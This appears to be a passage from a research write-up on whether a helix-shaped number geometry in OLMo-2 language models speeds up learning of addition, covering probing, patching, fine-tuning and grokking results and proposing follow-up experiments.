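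In fine-tuning experiments on OLMo-2 checkpoints, the helix helped while a model was still learning two-digit addition, but slightly hurt once the model could solve more than about 80% of the sums. For the 7B model after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, with 7,000 example sums, it cut the time to reach 90% accuracy about fivefold. The number geometry was already forming at that point. It reached half its final strength between 4 and 21 billion tokens, while the ability to step through numbers reached half its final strength between 84 and 210 billion. "Geometry" here means that a linear probe could read the expected coordinates. Probes often read coordinates for the wrong shape almost as well, so these results don't show when a helix in particular appeared.

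The model uses this geometry. When Hong and colleagues replaced a number's helix coordinates with another number's, the accuracy of the 7B checkpoint at 210 billion tokens fell from 49% to 2%. Moving the coordinates to their ideal positions without further training never improved accuracy, so deviations from those positions did not limit a given checkpoint's accuracy.

### Whether ordinary training takes the same route

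Several of Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the helix is a shortcut. They also fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with the finished model's geometry as the target. This changed accuracy by less than 3 points at each of the three checkpoints, while the ideal helix added 4 to 10. If the helix sped up the model's usual development, one would expect the model's own final geometry to help too. That geometry did help small models trained from scratch, perhaps because they had no number geometry to begin with, but it helped them less than the helix did.

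Other changes worked about as well as the helix. Splitting numbers into single digits let a model without the extra loss reach 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner on two-digit sums, and adding the helix then helped little. Giving each digit its own circle produced an average accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 88.2% for the helix. These changes build in place value, which a model with whole-number tokens would otherwise have to learn.

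Modular addition gives a clearer example of a shortcut. Hong and colleagues trained a network on Nanda and colleagues' task and pulled its number embeddings towards circles with frequencies 1 to 5. The network grokked up to four times sooner. The original network had learned five higher frequencies, so the intervention pushed the faster run towards a different solution.

To find out whether ordinary training needs the geometry, researchers would have to remove it. The shuffled helix imposes a wrong geometry instead of leaving the model with none, as Hong and colleagues point out, and Fu and colleagues' data removal took out too much other information about numbers. A more specific test would penalise a model whenever a probe can read the last digit from its number vectors, and compare it with a model that has an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to addition. If only the first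 penalty delays addition, readable last digits are probably part of how models ordinarily learn to add. The probe would also have to cover the layers after the first MLP, since the model could otherwise recover the digits there.

Comparing ordinary runs with different seeds could help check, without intervening, whether the geometry limits how soon a model can add. If it does, models in which the geometry forms earlier should also learn addition earlier, even after accounting for how well each model predicts text in general. Hong and colleagues' runs without the helix, eight for each setting, would be a good place to start.

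Researchers could also directly compare the circuits in an ordinary model and one trained with the helix, each taken when it reaches 50% accuracy. They could use the same addition problems to measure which neurons combine the numbers and how strongly each path affects the answer. The circuits would count as the same only if they differed no more than those of ordinary models trained from different seeds. The two models could still have formed the same circuit in different ways, so the comparison should include earlier checkpoints, matched by accuracy instead of training step.
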